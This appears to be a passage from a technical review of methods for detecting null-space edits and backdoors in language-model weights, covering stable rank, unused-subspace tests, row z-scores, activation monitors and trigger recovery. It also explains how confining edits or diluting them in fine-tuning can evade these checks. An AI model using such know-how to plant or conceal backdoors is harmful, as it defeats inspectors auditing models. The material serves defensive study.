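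Altaf compared pretrained matrices with noise by measuring stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Stable rank is low when the largest singular value is large relative to the rest. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the pretrained matrices average 0.178 of the maximum possible stable rank, compared with 0.436 for noise. If the stable rank of the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix were below that of noise by the same factor, its largest singular value would be about 5.75 instead of 3.67. The value of 3.70 that the null-space edit produces in pure noise would then not stand out from the singular values that training had already created.

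Researchers who study healthy models treat outliers as signs of learning. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the edge of the bulk to separate learned structure from a random-like remainder, but describes this threshold as only approximate because trained weights can have heavy-tailed spectra. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as an outlier only if it exceeds the edge by more than random fluctuation would explain. A value that far beyond the edge shows that the matrix contains structure, but training produces structure far more often than tampering does.

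*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Youssef et al., 2026) provides some evidence that edits reach the top of the spectrum. Edited facts were largely concentrated in the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix, and removing those directions can undo the edits. But undoing an edit this way does not require distinguishing it from learned structure. According to the paper, one singular component may hold information about several facts, so the strongest directions probably contain both edits and learned structure.

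The noise model may fit the unused part WP better than it fits the whole matrix. If training never changes the weights in the unused directions, they keep their random initial values, and any strong direction among them would be suspicious. The calculation for the 1,000 unused directions would then be roughly right even for a trained model. Whether training leaves those weights unchanged depends on how gradients work.

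### Why plain gradient updates stay within the activations

During training, the model processes an example, compares its answer with the desired one and calculates how the output of each matrix should have differed. Call this error signal δ. For a matrix that receives the activation a, the gradient from one token is

δaᵀ

For example, if δ = (1, −1) and a = (2, 1, 0), the gradient is

```
[  2  1  0 ]
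[ -2 -1  0 ]
```

The third column is zero because the third entry of the activation is zero. Every row is a multiple of the activation, and plain gradient descent only adds up such matrices. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) states the general result that the updates lie in the span of the inputs. If all training activations are clean, then ΔWP = 0 no matter how long training lasts.

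The share of a weight change that lies in the unused subspace is 1 for a null-space edit and 0 for plain gradient training on clean data. The unused-subspace test relies on this difference, so an inspector would compare the suspect model's share with the shares for harmless fine-tunes.

Clean activations normally have a small component in the directions that P treats as unused. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, give a bound for this case. Let the columns of A be the training activations and those of G the error signals, so that the total gradient is B = GAᵀ. Then

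‖BP‖ ≤ σ₁(G) ‖PA‖

Activations that barely enter the unused subspace can therefore write only a little there. This bound limits the size of the leak but not its share of B, because contributions from different tokens can cancel and make B small. Even a small leak could then be a large fraction of B. Ruscio and Thompson found that more than 90% of the per-token gradient norm cancels in query and key matrices, but to about the same extent inside and outside the 50 strongest activation directions. In their experiments, cancellation made the updates smaller without changing their direction.

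### Where the argument weakens

Most developers use Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on that weight's recent gradients. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (2017) points out that these separate step sizes take updates out of the span of the inputs.

For example, suppose that activations have two dimensions and every clean activation is a multiple of (2, 1), so the unused direction is (1, −2). A plain gradient update for one output is also a multiple of (2, 1), so it has no component in the unused direction. Adam's first step makes both entries almost equal in size, so the update points along (1, 1), and 10% of its squared norm lies in the unused direction.

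Ruscio and Thompson measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small language model. During continued training on ordinary text, the share of the raw gradient in the 50 strongest activation directions matched the share of activation variance there, with a ratio of 1.01. For Adam's steps, the ratio was 0.64. When they trained the model on chosen responses or on human preferences, the ratio was 0.71 for the raw gradient and 0.31 for Adam's steps. The rest of each step went into weaker directions. They used no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay cannot explain the difference.

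Weight decay also changes the weights in unused directions. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small fraction, which adds a multiple of −W to ΔW and therefore a multiple of −WP to ΔWP. In the three-dimensional example, a sixth of the squared norm of W is in the unused column, so a sixth of the squared norm of any pure weight-decay update is there too. An inspector with the reference could recognise weight decay by checking whether ΔWP is a negative multiple of WP. A null-space edit generally would not have this form.

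Random initialisation matters only when there is no reference, because subtracting a reference cancels the starting weights. An inspector who has only W will find substantial weight in unused directions even if the model is unedited. In the 4,096 × 14,336 noise matrix, 1,000 input directions contain 6.98% of the squared norm, and adding the null-space edit of norm 2 raises this share to only 6.99%. The share is therefore almost useless for finding a single edit, and the inspector would have to look for an outlier in the singular values of WP instead. If weight decay had halved the starting weights in those directions, the threshold for such an outlier would also be halved.

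The argument can fail even with plain gradient descent if the model is trained on new data. The updates lie in the span of the training data's activations, and that data may differ from the inspector's clean sample. A company that fine-tunes an English model on Hindi text or medical records may write to directions that English web text hardly uses. The choice of sample also affects measurements. For Llama-3-8B, Ruscio and Thompson found that the strongest 50 activation directions contained 3.4 times the share of the update expected by chance when they estimated the directions from Wikipedia text, and 4.2 times when they used assistant conversations.

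Some legitimate training methods are designed to avoid used directions. Gradient Projection Memory trains a network on new tasks while removing the part of each update that would affect earlier tasks. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) applies the method to networks that several parties train together without keeping old data. If an inspector's clean sample came from the earlier tasks, such a harmless update would score close to 1, just as a null-space edit would.

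Activations also drift during training, since changes in earlier layers alter what later layers receive, but the strongest directions seem to be stable. *ZO-Act* (2026) found that the dominant activation direction changed little over three epochs of fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a small reasoning task. Ruscio and Thompson compared the 50 strongest directions before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The average cosine between the two sets was about 0.89 for both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, against about 0.1 for random sets. However, the test depends on the weakest directions, and we can infer little about them from the strongest. Even a small shift in a strong direction can move noticeable activity into a direction that was almost empty.

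### How much of a harmless update lies in weak directions

Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, provide the most favourable evidence for the gradient argument. They wanted to combine fine-tuned models without the training data, so they tried to estimate the missing activation statistics from the weight difference. They show that, under suitable conditions, ΔWᵀΔW is approximately proportional to C. If the two were exactly proportional, the share of a harmless ΔW in the unused subspace would equal the share of the activations' squared length there, which is tiny by definition.

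Their theorem covers full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. It bounds the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, by the sum of three errors. The first comes from products between different examples and training steps, the second from any correlation between activations and the size of the gradient, and the third from drift. Hameed and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks and found that all three errors were relatively small and that drift was the smallest.

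Even when the angle between C and ΔWᵀΔW is small, a large share of the update's squared norm can lie in directions that clean activations don't use. Suppose all clean activations lie along one direction, so C has only one nonzero eigenvalue, say 100. Suppose ΔWᵀΔW also has an eigenvalue of 100 in that direction, plus an eigenvalue of 0.05 in each of 10,000 unused directions. The angle between the two matrices is only about 3 degrees, but the small eigenvalues add up to 500, so 83% of the update's squared norm is in the unused subspace. The angle barely reflects this share because it depends mostly on the few largest eigenvalues, whereas the test adds up all the small ones.

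Ruscio and Thompson measured this share in six models that had received further training to follow instructions or match human preferences. They subtracted the base model's weights from each model's. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, they calculated how much of the change to the query and key matrices lay in the 50 strongest activation directions. The last column of the table gives the share of a randomly oriented change that would lie in 50 directions.

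| Model and training | Activation variance in the top 50 directions | Squared norm of ΔW in the same directions | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 47.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preferences | 47.7% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions | 44.2% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructions | 61.0% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 42.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
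| Mistral-7B, instructions | 46.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Harmless updates favour the strongest activation directions only slightly. Those directions hold around half of the activation variance, but at least 96% of each update lies outside them. Ruscio and Thompson attribute this gap to Adam's effect building up over long training, but they did not track these models during training to confirm it.

The other directions hold the remaining 39% to 57% of the variance, so at least some of them are in use. These results therefore do not give the share that an unused-subspace test would measure for a harmless model. Ruscio and Thompson also excluded directions with near-zero variance, which are the ones the test examines. They did not measure the input side of the feed-forward output matrices, the ones fact editors usually change. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a harmless model's share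 would be near zero.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning updates overlap less than expected by chance with a model's principal weights, the entries that are largest after a low-rank approximation, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. Because these are individual weights and not activation directions, the finding does not show that reinforcement learning writes to the unused subspace. It is still a good reason to include models trained with reinforcement learning among the harmless models used for comparison.

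### Turning the argument into a test

If harmless updates lie in the unused subspace no more than random updates would, the share of a harmless update in that subspace is at most about the fraction of input directions that are unused. For 1,000 of 14,336 directions, that is 7%, compared with 100% for a pure null-space edit. This contrast depends on a strict cut-off for counting a direction as unused, so the inspector's unused subspace may be much smaller than the one the editor used.

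The size of any legitimate fine-tuning in the weight difference matters just as much. Altaf found that the changes from released base models to their assistant versions were 1% to 13% of the size of the weights. For the example matrix, that range corresponds to norms of about 1.5 to 20. The table shows the effect of adding the null-space edit of norm 2, assuming the fine-tuning spreads evenly over all input directions.

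| Size of the legitimate fine-tuning | Unused share without the edit | Unused share with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | undefined, since ΔW = 0 | 100% |
| 1% of the weights | 7.0% | 66% |
| 13% of the weights | 7.0% | 7.9% |

A large fine-tune dilutes the edit until the share looks almost normal. Looking for an outlying singular value in ΔWP should be more sensitive. If the 13% fine-tune were random noise, its largest singular value in the 1,000 unused directions would be about 0.25, and the edit would produce a separate one of about 2.0.

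But real updates also have strong directions. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction held 4.2% of the squared norm on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. In an update of norm 20, a direction with 4.2% of the squared norm would have strength 4.1, twice that of the edit. If such directions lie mainly in the subspace that normal inputs use, projecting onto the unused subspace would remove them and leave the edit visible, but if Adam or a new training domain puts them in the unused subspace, they would look much like edits.

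No published study appears to have run the unused-subspace test as a detector, using either the share or the singular values of ΔWP. Null-space edits should score high according to the algebra. But the false-positive rate depends on how harmless fine-tunes score with the same cut-off, matrices and clean inputs, which nobody seems to have measured.

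## Comparing a suspect with a trusted reference

Researchers have tested several other ways of examining ΔW, but mainly on ordinary backdoors, so most of what we can say about how these methods apply to null-space edits is inference. The exception is the simplest method, checking whether ΔW is zero.

### Exact comparison and hashes

If nobody was supposed to change a model, a single nonzero entry in ΔW proves that someone did. Confining the edit to unused directions does not hide it from this test, which does not depend on activations.

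The inspector can use a digest of the original instead of a full copy. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes this digest, a 256-bit number, from a file of any size. Changing any part of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. If the suspect's digest matches the original's, the files are almost certainly identical.

The original's hash has to come from a source that an attacker could not alter. Tanveer, in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that a hash from the same untrusted source as the model shows only that the two match. Digital signatures address this by tying the files to a publisher. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has published a standard signature format for models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that checks a model against its signature and the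 signer's claimed identity.

Some harmless operations also change the digest, such as converting the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The inspector can convert the reference the same way and subtract again, and the difference should then be zero.

Exact comparison stops being useful once the inspector expects a change. Full fine-tuning alters most entries of the matrices it trains, so the inspector has to tell suspicious changes from legitimate ones.

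### Which part of the difference confinement affects

Each singular value of ΔW has an input direction and an output direction. A null-space edit satisfies ΔW = ΔWP, so all its input directions must lie in the unused subspace, but its output directions can be anything.

The smallest null-space edit for one activation changes the output only in the direction of r. The smallest unconstrained edit changes it in the same direction but is weaker.

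Detectors that use output directions should therefore find a confined edit at least as easily as an unconfined one with the same effect. Detectors that pass activations through ΔW should show almost no response to ordinary activations and a clear response only to those with a component in the unused subspace. The predictions below for individual detectors follow from this algebra, and nobody appears to have tested them except where a measurement is given.

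### Looking for unusual rows

Each row of ΔW affects one entry of the output. Tanveer calculates the norm of every row and flags any row whose norm is more than three standard deviations above the average. A second, spectral check flags ΔW if it is concentrated in a few singular directions.

Tanveer edited Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to produce a short marker when a trigger was present. The edit changed 6,092 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the original and edited models agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested. The KL divergence between their predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged 0.000015. Two GPT-2 models given the same fine-tuning with different random seeds differed by 0.057, although a comparison across models is only a rough guide.

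The edit was easy to detect in the weights. Both changed matrices contained outlying rows, and the highest row z-score was 226.27. The spectral check flagged only one of the two matrices.

A score of 226 suggests an enormous change, but the score does not measure the size of the edit. Suppose that k of a matrix's n rows change by the same amount and the rest do not change at all. The z-score of each changed row is then

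z = √((n − k) / k)

The size of the change cancels out of the formula. Phi-2's vocabulary matrices have 51,200 rows, and the formula gives 226.27 when only one of them changes. The reported score is therefore the highest possible for a matrix of that size, and a much smaller change to the same row would have produced the same score. The score shows that the edit affected very few rows, which an inspector with the exact reference could also see by subtracting it from the suspect and looking for nonzero rows.

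For the smallest null-space edit, the norm of row i is |rᵢ|/‖Pk‖. The divisor is the same for every row, so the z-scores of the norms depend only on r, and confining the edit to the null space does not change them. If the entries of r were normally distributed, the highest z-score in an edit to a matrix with 4,096 rows would be about 5, and around 37 rows would score above 3. But five or six rows would score above 3 even if ΔW were random noise, so that threshold is too low for a matrix of this size.

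Tanveer also made one edit modelled on the null-space method of Yin and colleagues. It changed clean activations by only about 0.00008 on a normalised scale, but it was obvious in the weight difference, where the highest row z-score was 31.9 and the whole change lay in a single singular direction. The score was probably so far above 5 because the edit changed a few outputs much more than the rest.

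### A harmless fine-tune with the same score

A legitimate fine-tune can also produce outlying rows. Tanveer compared three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original:

| Modification | Highest row z-score | Matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that adds a backdoor | 20.43 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 14.64 | 196 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | 196 |

The detector flagged all three. We can't estimate a false-positive rate from one harmless model, and the comparison is imperfect because that model trained on about half as many examples as the poisoned one. Even so, a threshold that separated 14.64 from 14.08 would be unlikely to work on other models. A null-space edit that has a z-score of about 5 on its own would probably not stand out among the outlying rows of such a fine-tune.

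Some failed edits also produced high scores. Edited versions of Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B had z-scores of 105 and 92, but neither produced the intended text in its baseline test. An outlying row is therefore evidence of a concentrated change, whether or not the change is malicious or works as intended.

For these reasons, Tanveer's full scanner does not label a model "backdoored" from weight anomalies alone. It also runs the model with candidate trigger tokens and searches the output for suspicious actions, such as requests to launch a program. In a test on 22 model files without reference weights, it labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so someone would have to review every harmless model by hand. Tanveer had refined the rules on these files, so results on new ones could be worse.

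A scanner that checks for actions could easily underrate an edit that changes a model's text output. Tanveer used a fact-editing method to give GPT-2 a hidden output that was not an action. The edit worked and had a row z-score of 16.95, but the scanner labelled the result only "suspicious".

### Monitoring activations along the changed directions

An inspector can use the weight difference to decide what to watch while the model runs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts with the matrices that produce the output of each attention and feed-forward step. Each layer adds these outputs to a running vector called the residual stream.

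For each such matrix, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights to get ΔW and keep its 20 strongest output directions. As the model processes text, they calculate the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They record the lowest and highest values from ordinary conversations and flag any later input that produces a value outside this range.

The range should become more reliable as the monitor processes more text. Suppose n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction. If the next conversation comes from the same distribution, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has up to 1,280 directions, so the bound after 50,000 conversations is about 5%, and the measured rates were lower.

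Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Some of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a low-rank change to each matrix it adapts.

| Training method | Triggered conversations flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 66.7% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, averages for three kinds of trigger | 56.4% to 98.6% | 0.97% to 1.04% |
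| Reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback, average of five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

For full fine-tuning, the detection rate ranged from 8% to 100% across individual checkpoints, so a good average is little assurance to someone checking a single model.

Examining directions separately worked better than measuring the total change. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, a simpler detector flagged inputs for which the base and fine-tuned models had very different activations overall. It caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, compared with 98.7% to 100% for the method in *Watch the Weights*. Ordinary safety training also changes how a model processes harmful requests, and measuring the total change does not separate this effect from that of the backdoor.

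The reference weights also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was still perfect on two of the five models. On another, the monitor flagged 7.4% of triggered conversations and 9.7% of ordinary ones, which is no better than chance.

A null-space edit should be visible to this monitor. Fact editors usually change feed-forward output matrices, which the monitor covers, and the edit adds the same r to the output on the special input whether or not it is confined. Confinement can make the edit easier to detect by moving it up the list of strongest directions. In the earlier example, the null-space edit had norm 2 and the unconstrained edit had norm 0.2. If the legitimate fine-tuning in ΔW were random noise of norm 20, its largest singular value would be about 0.48, so the null-space edit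 would rank first and the unconstrained edit would be hidden by the noise. Real fine-tunes have some stronger directions, but an edit could rank below several of them and still be among the top 20.

The monitor can still miss the edit if ordinary activations already vary widely along r. More importantly, it flags inputs rather than models. Zhong and Raghunathan note that it cannot detect a backdoor if no input contains the trigger. It could stop a backdoor after deployment, but an inspector who must accept or reject a checkpoint before deployment may never see an input with the trigger.

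### Turning directions into words

An inspector can also try to interpret the output directions of ΔW with a technique called the logit lens. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying an output direction by the same matrix gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the change makes the model output. The technique is less accurate in early and middle layers, because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output.

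Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, correct for the later layers by estimating their average effect on a direction. They tested the method on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One model mentioned whales in its answers when a trigger was present, so a good method should rank "whale" near the top. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

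In half of these settings, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the models to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger, which makes these settings especially relevant to null-space edits. Two methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text then ranked the revealing words far lower, while the weight-based method was mostly unaffected. The training discouraged changes on clean inputs but did not restrict ΔW to a subspace, so these were not null-space edits. The result still agrees with the algebra, in that a trained behaviour can be detectable in the weights even when it leaves no trace on ordinary text.

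For a null-space edit to a fact, the main output direction is r, which moves the output towards the new answer. The words with the highest scores may therefore well include that answer. In a batch of many edits, each singular direction could mix several answers and be harder to interpret.

The ranking compares methods but is not yet a detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues need to know the revealing word to score a result, but a real inspector has only lists of tokens and must decide whether anything in them is suspicious. An inspector could easily be misled, as Petrowitsch and colleagues found when they trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In one case, words about refusing requests looked like evidence of a backdoor until the controls showed otherwise.

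Bulut gives such lists to a language model to review, in the one-page summary described earlier. The reviewer's verdicts depended on the relevant evidence. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, but still flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. On LoRA adapters, the method flagged none of 48 backdoored models. The same reviewer flagged 41 of those 48 when given a summary of a few test runs.

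One of the two tables in Bulut's summary would probably not show a well-confined edit. A script builds this table by passing the embeddings of ordinary tokens through the last feed-forward step of both models and comparing the outputs. If these embeddings produce ordinary activations inside that step, a null-space edit does not change the outputs. The other table lists tokens along the strongest output directions, which confinement does not hide. But those directions showed both the original word and its replacement in only 10 of 17 backdoored models used for development, so they don't reliably show the full change.

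Methods that read output directions have two further limitations. They cover only matrices that write into the residual stream, so they miss changes confined to other matrices. They also assume that entries in the same position in the two checkpoints have the same function. Someone can rearrange a network's internal units without affecting any output, but ΔW then becomes large everywhere and no longer shows what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that an inspector could detect this because ΔW would be unusually large.

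### Searching for the trigger

Khilar's method works from the input side and tries to name the trigger. Its basic measurement is a token's salience:

‖ΔWx‖

Here x is the activation that the token normally produces as input to the matrix. Khilar measures it by placing the token after five neutral sentence openings, running the base model on each and averaging the activations. A high salience means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the matrix responds to that token.

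Because unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, Khilar converts each token's salience into a z-score. The reference is one harmless fine-tune, and the mean and standard deviation come from the ten pairs among five others. Khilar calculates these scores at several places in the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest score and reports the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

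After fixing the rules, Khilar tested them on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M (vocabulary of 49,152 tokens) and six in GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for instance, the method returned "ledger". Attackers who knew the statistic in advance reduced recovery to zero.

The result is impressive, but all 14 models performed the same artificial task and had fewer than 400 million parameters. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a related input-side method on their larger model, it ranked the trigger just as highly in a harmless control whose training prompts contained the same phrase. Such a method can therefore pick up any phrase that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise. To guard against this, Khilar included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers,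 and still identified the trigger. Even so, an inspector would have to test whether a suggested token changes the model's behaviour.

Khilar also shows that the evidence of a backdoor can be in different weights from the backdoor itself. After he restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The trace therefore correlates with the trigger but is not the mechanism behind the backdoor. An inspector who finds the trace still does not know which weights to repair or whether the backdoor is active.

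The same scores can also be used to detect whether a model has any backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among harmless models that were not used to define the normal baseline. Every backdoored model exceeded it, but so did two of six harmless models trained at a different learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to the size typical of harmless fine-tunes removed both false alarms without losing any detections. This suggests the correction can help, but six harmless models are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate.

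As published, Khilar's method would miss a typical null-space edit to a fact. It examines the matrices that take in the residual stream at the start of each attention and feed-forward step, whereas fact-editing methods usually change the matrix at the end of the feed-forward step. An inspector could apply the same formula to that matrix, using the activations that enter it.

For the smallest null-space edit, the salience of an activation x would be

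‖ΔWx‖ = ‖r‖ |(Pk)ᵀx| / ‖Pk‖²

For a confined edit, the salience is ‖r‖ for the edited activation k and zero for clean activations, apart from leakage. An unconstrained edit also gives ‖r‖ for k, but its salience is nonzero for any other activation that partly resembles k. In the three-dimensional example, the confined edit and the smallest unconstrained edit both give a salience of 3 for k. The confined edit gives 0 for all the clean activations, while the unconstrained edit gives 1.5 for the clean activation (1, 0, 0). Confinement therefore makes the special input easier to distinguish from ordinary ones.

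The salience signal might survive a large legitimate fine-tune. If the fine-tune were random noise of norm 20, it would change the output by about 1.7 for any activation of length 10. Adding the null-space edit, with ‖r‖ = 2, would raise the change to about 2.6, but only for the edited activation. The same edit raised the share measured by the unused-subspace test only from 7.0% to 7.9%. Salience is more sensitive to the edit because it is measured on one input at a time, while the share averages over the whole matrix.

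This advantage depends on testing the right activation. A rare word used as a trigger may produce an unusual activation even in a neutral sentence. But if the edit responds only to a combination of common words, each word on its own may produce an ordinary activation, so every token in the vocabulary could have a salience close to zero.

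## Direct tests on null-space edits

Researchers have tested weight inspection on models edited with AlphaEdit. When they had the weights from before and after the edits, they could name nearly all the edited subjects. When they had only the edited weights, a method that could recover the new fact from edits made with other techniques failed almost completely. These tests covered only edits to facts, so applying the results to backdoors requires some argument.

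### Edited activations in the row space

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, by Zhiyu Sun, Minrui Luo and colleagues, describes a privacy problem with model editing. If a company edits a model so that it no longer reveals Alice's phone number, someone with the weights from before and after the edit can work out from the difference that the edit concerns Alice, and then ask the old model for her number. An auditor can use the same calculation to find out what an undisclosed edit changed.

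For a batch of N facts, let R = V₁ − WK₁ contain the output changes that the editor wants. If there are no earlier edits to protect, AlphaEdit's update is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The inverse at the end makes it hard to see which input directions the update uses. Sun and colleagues rewrite the formula so that the inverse is in the middle:

ΔW = R(I + K₁ᵀPK₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀP

The two forms are equal because K₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I) and (I + K₁ᵀPK₁)K₁ᵀP both multiply out to K₁ᵀPK₁K₁ᵀP + K₁ᵀP.

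Each row of the last factor, K₁ᵀP, is the projected activation Pk of one fact. The factors to its left only combine these rows linearly, so the row space of ΔW lies in the span of the projected activations. For a single fact, the update is r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pk‖²), whose only input direction is Pk.

This holds even if P is a poor estimate of the unused subspace, because the rewritten formula is valid for whatever projector the editor used.

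Sun and colleagues prove that the rank of ΔW equals the number of edits, N, if the columns of R are linearly independent and so are those of PK₁. In a space with thousands of dimensions, both conditions almost always hold unless N is close to the size of the matrix. If the editor saves the weights as 16-bit numbers, rounding errors can give ΔW a much higher rank, and the inspector would have to count only the singular values that are clearly larger than those caused by rounding.

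### Naming the edited subjects

To get from the row space to names, Sun and colleagues need a list of candidate subjects. They place the N strongest input directions of ΔW side by side as the columns of a matrix V. They then insert each candidate's name into a fixed sentence, "The mother tongue of … is …", and run the unedited model on it. At the first layer that the editor changed, they record the activation k for the last token of the name. The candidate's score is

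ρ = ‖VᵀPk‖ / ‖Pk‖

A candidate's score is the fraction of the length of Pk that remains after projecting it onto the row space of ΔW. Suppose the unused subspace has two dimensions and a single edit acts along (0.6, 0.8). A candidate with Pk = (3, 4) scores 1, one with (5, 0) scores 0.6, and one with (4, −3) scores 0. The method returns the N candidates with the highest scores.

Khilar's salience is similar to the score ρ, but it measures how much ΔW changes the output, so it increases with the size of the activation and of the edit, whereas ρ depends only on direction.

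Most of the edits were not about anyone's mother tongue, but the fixed sentence still works because the activation at the end of a name depends mainly on the name. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 3, more than half of the model's attention went to the tokens of the name, and the same name produced very similar activations in different sentences.

They edited GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10, 50 or 100 facts at a time and searched for the edited subjects in a list of 2,000 names. They also tried a baseline that uses only outputs. It inserts each name into the same sentence, compares the next-token predictions of the original and edited models, and picks the N names with the largest differences. The table shows recall, the share of edited subjects found, after 100 AlphaEdit edits.

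| Model | CounterFact, from weights | CounterFact, from outputs | ZsRE, from weights | ZsRE, from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Across all batch sizes, recall on AlphaEdit ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 using weights and from 0.43 to 0.98 using outputs. Picking 100 names at random would give a recall of 0.05. The output-based baseline did best with ten edits. With larger batches, the effects of different edits on the outputs overlap and are harder to separate.

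Bulut's comparison of weights and outputs showed no such advantage for the weights. Part of the difference may come from the baseline here, which uses a sentence about the subject's mother tongue even when the edit changed the location of a company's headquarters. Using four other general sentences did not improve the baseline much on Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, while recall from the weights was at least 0.94 with every sentence.

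Recall from the weights was still at least 0.95 after up to ten successive batches of 100 AlphaEdit edits. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the list still had 2,000 names, half of them would have been edited by then and random picks would have a recall of 0.5. A more convincing test extended the list to ten million names, which lowered recall by at most three percentage points, but it used only MEMIT.

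The method also needs the projector P. On Llama 3, Sun and colleagues got recall as good when they estimated the covariance for P from 10 text samples as when they used 100,000. This is probably because P hardly matters here, since AlphaEdit's default projector for this model is close to the identity. The result is therefore only weak evidence that 10 samples would be enough for an edit confined to a much smaller subspace.

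Once they have identified the edited subject, Sun and colleagues work out which fact about it changed. They insert the subject's name into 1,000 sentence templates and look for the one where the edited model is much more certain of the next token than the original was. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the right template was among the top 20 in 87% to 100% of cases on CounterFact and in 42% to 87% on ZsRE. An auditor could then prompt the edited model with the completed template and read the new answer.

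### What the inspector must already know

Sun and colleagues' results require an inspector who has the weights from immediately before and after the edits, knows the editing method and its settings, and has a candidate list that contains every edited subject. Under these conditions, they prove that the inspection method identifies exactly the edited subjects, provided that those subjects' activations lie closer to the row space than every other subject's by some fixed angle. Whether real activations are separated this well has to be tested experimentally.

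The method would break down if ΔW also contained ordinary fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning normally gives a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix a ΔW of rank 4,096, so the inspector would infer 4,096 edits and flag all 2,000 names on the list. The scores would not help, because a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.53. The inspector could keep only the strongest few directions, but the edit might not be among them.

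The method also does not determine whether a model has been edited. It always returns N names, where N is the rank of ΔW. Recall measures how well it ranks subjects in a model known to contain edits, so the experiments give no false-positive rate for harmless models.

Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can make the row space misleading, though doing this to a large degree somewhat harms the model.

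### Finding an edit without the original matrix

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the inspector much less information. The inspector has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix, and knows nothing about the fact that changed.

Their main experiments use ROME, which makes a rank-one change. They reason that the change must be strong to make the model prefer the new answer, so it should appear among the top singular directions of the edited matrix. To check, they compared the known change with each of these directions. In GPT2-XL, the strongest direction was almost the same as the change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the next three directions had similarities between 0.25 and 0.37, so the edit was spread over several directions.

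If the edit is in the edited matrix's strongest directions, deleting them should remove it. Youssef and colleagues deleted the k strongest directions and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it gave before the edit. They also tried to read the new answer from the matrix. They gave the model a fixed, meaningless input of five new tokens, inserted one edited matrix after another, and trained a nearby layer to output the answer each edit had introduced. They trained on 600 edited matrices and tested on matrices the model had not seen.

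| Model edited with ROME | New answer read correctly | Original answer restored, at the best k | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |

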